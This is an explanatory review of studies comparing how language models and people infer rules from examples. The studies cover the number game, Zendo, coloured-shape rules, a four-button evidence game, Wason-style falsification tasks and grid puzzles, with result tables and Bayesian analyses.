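The 2023 learner sees all the examples in a set at once. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version that keeps a small pool of hypotheses and updates it as evidence arrives. After each new observation, a language model rewrites the hypotheses that fit worst. The algorithm then reweights the whole pool, drops improbable hypotheses and copies probable ones.

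The 2024 study tested this on a version of Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. They see one arrangement that follows the rule, build seven of their own to test their ideas, and then judge eight new ones. The R² column shows how well each system predicted which judgements people found easy or hard, across ten rules.

| Player | Correct out of 8 | R² with human accuracy |
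|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | – |
| Language model playing directly | 4.60 | 0.25 |
| Pool of strict rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |
| Pool of fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |

With strict rules, explicitly weighing hypotheses made the system much more accurate than the language model playing directly, but its errors were less like people's. The system resembled people only when the researchers added the assumption that rules could be fuzzy, holding most of the time but sometimes failing.

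*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, published in September 2026, applies the same method to the number game. It models an experiment by Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman, in which people saw seven numbers one at a time and the order varied:

- 31 early: 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 31 late: 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

People who saw 31 early settled on something like "numbers around 30" and kept to it, although most of the later numbers were multiples of three. People who saw it late settled on multiples of three and ignored the 31.

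An exact Bayesian learner can't show this effect, because both groups saw the same seven numbers. With a lapse rate of 0.1, the likelihood of "21 to 39" is about 1,200 times that of "multiples of three" in either order. Even if the rule has 150 times the prior probability of a single interval, as it does on the standard list with a rule bias (λ) of 1/2, the interval is still about 8 times as probable as the rule.

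When the pool of hypotheses is small, the order of the examples can affect the result. If 31 arrives late, the pool may already contain only variations on "multiples of three". None of them predicts 31, so they all lose the same share of their weight and their relative probabilities don't change. An interval can become the most probable hypothesis only if the language model happens to suggest one. If 31 arrives early, it rules out "multiples of three" before that hypothesis has much support.

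The model reproduced both order effects. It used fewer hypotheses than the model Thaker and colleagues built for the task, and fitted people better. People who had to memorise three other numbers during the game stuck even more firmly to their early ideas, and cutting the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had a similar effect. The researchers chose the size of that cut, so the result shows only that a smaller pool could explain the effect of distraction, not that distraction makes people consider fewer concepts.

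Unlike the 2023 learner, this one doesn't seem to use the size principle. Its published likelihood depends only on whether each example fits the hypothesis, which amounts to weak sampling. Its prior shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each extra word in the description. If the pool contained only "even numbers" and "powers of two" after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the learner would give "even numbers" a probability of 0.73 because that description is one word shorter, whereas people strongly prefer "powers of two". The order effects support the idea of a small, changing pool, but not this way of weighting the hypotheses in it.

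The 2026 study still used GPT-4 as its main language model. It deliberately avoided models trained to reason before answering, to get many plausible suggestions rather than one best answer. Its finding that language models alone don't behave like people in these tasks is therefore weak evidence about current reasoning models. The study leaves open whether future models could learn to imitate sound methods of inference without explicit reweighting.

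### Tenenbaum's argument for combining the two

*Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues for this division of labour as a general approach to both AI and the study of the mind. In Tenenbaum's view, thinking depends on models of the world and probabilistic reasoning about them, both of which exist before language. A language model should therefore translate between words and these world models, and retrieve relevant knowledge, while a probabilistic program does the reasoning. A probabilistic program is code that describes how uncertain events come about, so that a computer can infer the likely causes of what it observes.

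In one of the essay's examples, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judge which colour is more likely to fall if someone bumps it. A language model turns each description into code for a physical simulation. Averaged over a few translations and a few runs, the simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier model predicted the judgements of people who saw pictures. Tenenbaum contrasts this with a 2025 study in which language models that process images struggled to match people on simple physical judgements. The comparison is suggestive but indirect, because those models had to interpret pictures, while the simulations started from text.

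A newer prototype also writes its own model of the situation. Given the results of several canoe races, it infers how strong each athlete is, and it can take into account an unexpected fact, such as one athlete having a stomach virus. Its judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary, and acknowledges that in each area where such models predict human reasoning very well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. The number game has the same limitation, because Codex supplied the concepts but a researcher wrote the likelihood.

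The main evidence that explicit reweighting is unnecessary comes from the network that Lake and colleagues tuned on human answers. It answers without writing out hypotheses or applying Bayes' rule, yet it predicted people's answers much better than the standard Bayesian learner did, even when that learner's prior was refitted. The tuned prior of 2023 may have the same limitation as the refitted one, because it also changes only how probable each concept is at the start. Proposals in English might do better than the fixed list, because they could include rules like "contains an 8". Testing that would mean running the proposing learner on the same 255 example sets and holding out whole sets, as Lake and colleagues did.

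Their network is not a language model, however, and it first learned to imitate a Bayesian learner. Without that stage, it did much worse. Explicit Bayesian reasoning may therefore be useful in training even if it is unnecessary when answering. A large language model starts with far more knowledge of numbers than that network did, so it might need less of this Bayesian training before being tuned on human answers.

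## Checking the result on other induction tasks

In the number game, o1-mini rarely generalised from one example and made little use of numerical closeness. Bazigaran and Sohn attribute such contrasts to fundamental differences in how people and language models infer mathematical concepts. The cause could also be the yes/no questions or a weakness in induction (inferring a general rule from examples).

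These explanations predict different results on other tasks. If language models differ from people because of how they handle numbers, they should resemble people when the examples are coloured shapes or words. If the yes/no format causes the difference, the difference should persist with shapes and shrink when the model can answer in some other way. If the cause is how the models do induction, the difference should appear whatever the material and the form of the answer. The older models that didn't follow the size principle in the number game didn't follow it with cities either, so numbers can't be the whole cause of that failure.

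### Learning rules about coloured shapes

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the task Ellis had used to test GPT-4. A learner sees a set of one to five objects, such as a small blue rectangle and a large green circle, and decides which are "wudsy". The learner then sees the correct labels and moves on to the next set. The sets come in lists of 25, with about 75 objects per list.

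Loo and colleagues call 34 of the 112 rules propositional because the label depends only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". In the other 78, the label also depends on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". For comparison, Loo and colleagues used existing answers from about 22 people per list.

The task still has a two-way answer, "True" or "False", but unlike in the number game, the learner sees negative examples as well as positive ones and gets feedback throughout. The objects also appear whether or not they fit the rule (weak sampling), so the task can't test the size principle.

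In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues tested ten models without extra training. The table shows the share of correct labels for eight of them. The other two, versions of GPT-2, could process only 14 sets and did worse than people on those sets.

| Learner | All rules, whole list | Propositional rules, last quarter | Other rules, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.774 | 0.932 | 0.792 |
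| GPT-4 | 0.764 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.685 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.769 | 0.953 | 0.754 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.681 | 0.829 | 0.666 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.734 | 0.916 | 0.740 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.760 | 0.892 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.795 | 0.969 | 0.784 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.751 | 0.812 | 0.754 |

The best models were about as accurate as people, but this is limited evidence that they generalise like people, because memorising labels can also give high accuracy on some rules. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. If all 27 are equally common, about nine in ten objects in the last quarter of a list have appeared before. On propositional rules, a learner who memorised the labels and guessed for new objects would score about 95% in that quarter, more than people did. Memorising works less well on the other rules, because the same object can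 be wudsy in one set and not in another.

Gemma also had an advantage over people. It labelled one object at a time and saw the correct labels of earlier objects in the same set, whereas people and the chat models had to label the whole set before getting feedback.

Ellis had found GPT-4 well below human accuracy on the same objects and rules. Loo and colleagues laid out the prompt differently, with the objects in a list and the earlier labels in the model's own replies. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies. When Loo and colleagues repeated their test in March 2025, with slightly different instructions, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.730. So some of the gap Ellis found may have come from the prompt or the model version.

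### Stating the rule

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to describe the rule before labelling each new set. On propositional rules, its labels agreed with its description 96.3% of the time. The number game study of May 2026 had found a mismatch between the rules that models state and the predictions they make, but GPT-4 showed almost none here. However, it wrote the labels straight after the description, which was then part of its input, so asking for the labels in a separate prompt would be a harder test.

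By the end of the list, GPT-4 had found a rule equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the propositional rules, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian learner that builds rules from logical operations. Of the other rules, GPT-4 found none and the Bayesian learner found 22.7%.

GPT-4's descriptions were often long. For "small and blue", it gave the correct but wordy "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)". For "one of the smallest", it combined sizes and shapes into a rule that fitted only 35% of the labels it had seen. It seemed to be collecting the features of earlier positive examples, which is closer to generalising by similarity than o1-mini's behaviour in the number game. Nobody knows whether people do the same, because the original experimenters found participants' descriptions too vague to analyse.

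### Tuning a language model on people's answers

For the third experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma 7B further, adjusting about 2% of its weights. If 70% of people had called an object wudsy, the training pushed the model's probability of "True" towards 0.7. Loo and colleagues then tested the model on new lists of objects for the same 112 rules.

The tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, up from about 48% before tuning, and predicted them better than the best existing Bayesian models. Its accuracy tended to rise and fall at the same points in a list as people's did. A version tuned on the correct labels accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules was not enough to reproduce people's answers.

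The Bayesian learner learned more rules overall, including some that people generally failed to learn. The tuned model usually resembled people on the rules it learned, but it missed a few that people could learn. It stayed close to chance on "same colour as another object".

The fourth experiment tested whether tuning had only taught the model habits specific to each rule. Loo and colleagues left 20 rules out of the training, and the model predicted people's answers on those rules about as well as before. The improvement did not extend to two further rules, which depended on whether an object had the majority or the minority colour. None of the original 112 rules involved that kind of comparison. The improvement seems to have carried over only to new combinations of familiar parts.

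Lake and colleagues applied their two-stage network to the same shape task. As in the number game, it predicted people better than the Bayesian learner did, with a log-likelihood of −69,424 against −79,023. Without first learning to imitate the Bayesian learner, the network did far worse, at −106,926. Gemma didn't need that stage, presumably because it had already learned enough about shapes and logic from its original training on text.

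These results show that a language model can learn, with tuning, to answer as people do. The number game comparisons all used untuned models, so these results are not evidence that those models already answer as people do.

### Weighing evidence and choosing it

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* uses a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds, so the player can't always make the most informative choice.

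Each red from a button multiplies the odds that it is the biased one by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. After two reds from button A and no other presses, the probability that A is biased is 0.52. If the next press of A shows green, the probability falls to 0.18. The player knows all four hypotheses from the start, so the game tests how well they weigh evidence, not whether they can think of the right rule.

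The study recruited 50 people, 46 of whom completed all 100 games, and ran more than 55,000 games with language models. People found the biased button about 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did roughly as well as people overall, and the top quarter of participants did about seven percentage points better.

To find out why players lost games, the study calculated how often a Bayesian decision-maker would have won with the evidence each player had gathered. The gap between this win rate and the player's own measures the loss from poor inference. The gap between it and a near-optimal player's win rate measures the loss from poor choice of buttons. Letting a model reason for longer mostly reduced the loss from poor inference. Some reasoning models weighed the evidence at least as well as people, but skilled people remained clearly better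 at choosing which button to press.

Two of the study's four fitted parameters help explain the improvement. The first measures memory. At 0, the player remembers all the evidence equally well, while at 0.2 an observation from five rounds ago counts for only a third as much as a new one. At negative values, early evidence counts for more than recent evidence. The second measures how reliably the player picks the most probable button. Longer reasoning generally moved the first parameter towards 0 and raised the second, which brought the models closer to skilled people.

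The player in the button game has to name one button, so choosing the most probable hypothesis is correct. The game therefore doesn't show whether reasoning models would average over hypotheses in the number game, where they should.

The strong reasoning models were also more human-like than language models tuned on human answers from many psychology experiments. Together with the narrow transfer that Loo and colleagues found, this suggests that tuning a model on one set of human judgements may not make it human-like on other tasks.

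### Testing one's own guess

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own evidence about number rules. A model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and is told whether they fit. It has 45 turns. The design adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people saw 2, 4, 6 and had to work out that the rule was "any increasing numbers".

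The test has 80 games, built from four groups of four rules. One rule in each group comes from the descriptions that people gave in Bigelow and Piantadosi's number game dataset, such as "all odd" or "all end with 1". So that dataset contains some stated rules as well as yes/no answers, and researchers could also compare the two for people. Jhaveri and colleagues excluded descriptions that mentioned numerical ranges, so their game does not test generalisation by numerical closeness.

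Suppose the first three numbers are 97, 67 and 37, and the model guesses "primes in descending order". If the true rule is "all positive", every set of descending primes will fit it, so testing only such sets will never reveal the mistake. Proposing 4, 6 and 8 would. Jhaveri and colleagues call the habit of testing only examples that fit one's guess confirmation bias. They measure it by dividing the number of tests that don't fit the guess by the number that do, so a lower ratio means more bias.

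They tested eleven models, counting versions with and without thinking mode separately. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. For all three sizes of Qwen3, thinking had opposite effects on the success rate and the ratio.

| Model | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
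|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

As in the button game, reasoning helped the models use evidence but did not help them choose it better. Simple advice in the prompt did improve their choices. When the six thinking models were advised to try numbers with the opposite of some feature, or to look for two complementary rules, their average success rose from 42% to 56%.

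Wason's participants showed the same bias. Only six of the 29 gave the correct rule on their first announcement, and those six averaged a ratio of 1.79, against 0.24 for the others. Without the extra advice, all eleven models had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. The comparison is rough because Wason used only one rule and let people decide when to announce a guess.

Testing examples that fit a guess can be useful, because it can show that the guess is too broad. But Jhaveri and colleagues mostly chose broad rules, and their opening numbers had to fit all four rules in a group, so a learner who assumes strong sampling will tend to start with a guess that is too narrow.

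Language models also choose tests poorly when the task uses words instead of numbers. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models 100 games in which they had to find a hidden category. For example, the opening examples might all be vertebrates when the category was "animals". The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, succeeded in 75% of games, and models that mostly tested examples fitting their guess did worse (a rank correlation of −0.78).

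### Which findings recur

A task with neither numbers nor yes/no answers helps separate the explanations further. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how one becomes the other, and draws the result for a new grid. They had a language model edit the correct program for each puzzle until the program reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of people's errors.

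People and language models made similar kinds of errors, with both tending to use rules that were too simple or explained only some of the examples. On one set of puzzles, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, while those the same procedure produced for correct answers were 5.2% shorter. But the procedure could not lengthen a program, so it would miss overcomplicated rules like those GPT-4 gave for the shapes.

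The next table compares these tasks with the number game. It also includes the artificial protein-classification task in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which has an exact Bayesian answer but no human data.

| Task | Evidence | Models | Closeness to people | Closeness to Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game (Bazigaran and Sohn) | One to four positive examples | o1-mini | Far after one example, closer after more | Far after one example, about as close as people after four |
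| Shape rules (Loo and colleagues) | About 75 objects, labelled after each guess | Ten, including GPT-4 and Gemma 7B | Best models similar in accuracy; tuned Gemma explains 84.8% of variation | GPT-4 finds fewer exact rules than the Bayesian learner |
| Four buttons (*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*) | 2 to 15 observations, chosen by the player | Many, with and without long reasoning | Close in inference with reasoning, behind skilled people in choosing evidence | Best models close in inference, not in choosing evidence |
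| Number triples (Jhaveri and colleagues) | One triple, then the model's own tests | Eleven | Similar bias, compared only loosely | Not measured |
| Word categories (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Three words, then the model's own tests | Twelve | No human data | Not measured |
| Grid puzzles (LeGris and colleagues) | A few worked examples | Open reasoning models, in four configurations | Similar kinds of errors | Not measured |
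| Invented proteins (*From Prompts to Posteriors*) | Results of up to six experiments | Five open models, plus Gemini 2.5 Pro | No human data | Far without reasoning, nearly exact with it on simple versions |

A network tuned on human answers predicts people better than a standard Bayesian learner does, and this finding clearly recurs across numbers and shapes. The benefit of reasoning also recurs, although *BayesBench* found that better inference doesn't always lead to better predictions.

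None of the other tasks in the table tests the failure to generalise from one example. A researcher could test it by telling a model that a small blue circle is wudsy, giving no other examples, and asking about the remaining 26 kinds of object. If the model rejected all of them and people didn't, numbers could not be the cause. Asking the model to rate each object's chances of being wudsy, instead of answering "True" or "False", would then test whether the answer format is the cause. The other tasks don't test the weak use of closeness either, since shapes and buttons have no natural equivalent of the number line and Jhaveri and colleagues left ranges out.

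The models' near-human results with shapes and grids make it unlikely that they are generally unable to do induction. The question format may still explain some of the mismatch. In most of the tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models gave inconsistent probabilities more than half the time when each question came in a separate conversation, but the two stronger models were mostly consistent when the questions came in the same conversation. Bazigaran and Sohn asked about each number separately, which may have caused some of the irregularities in their models' answers.
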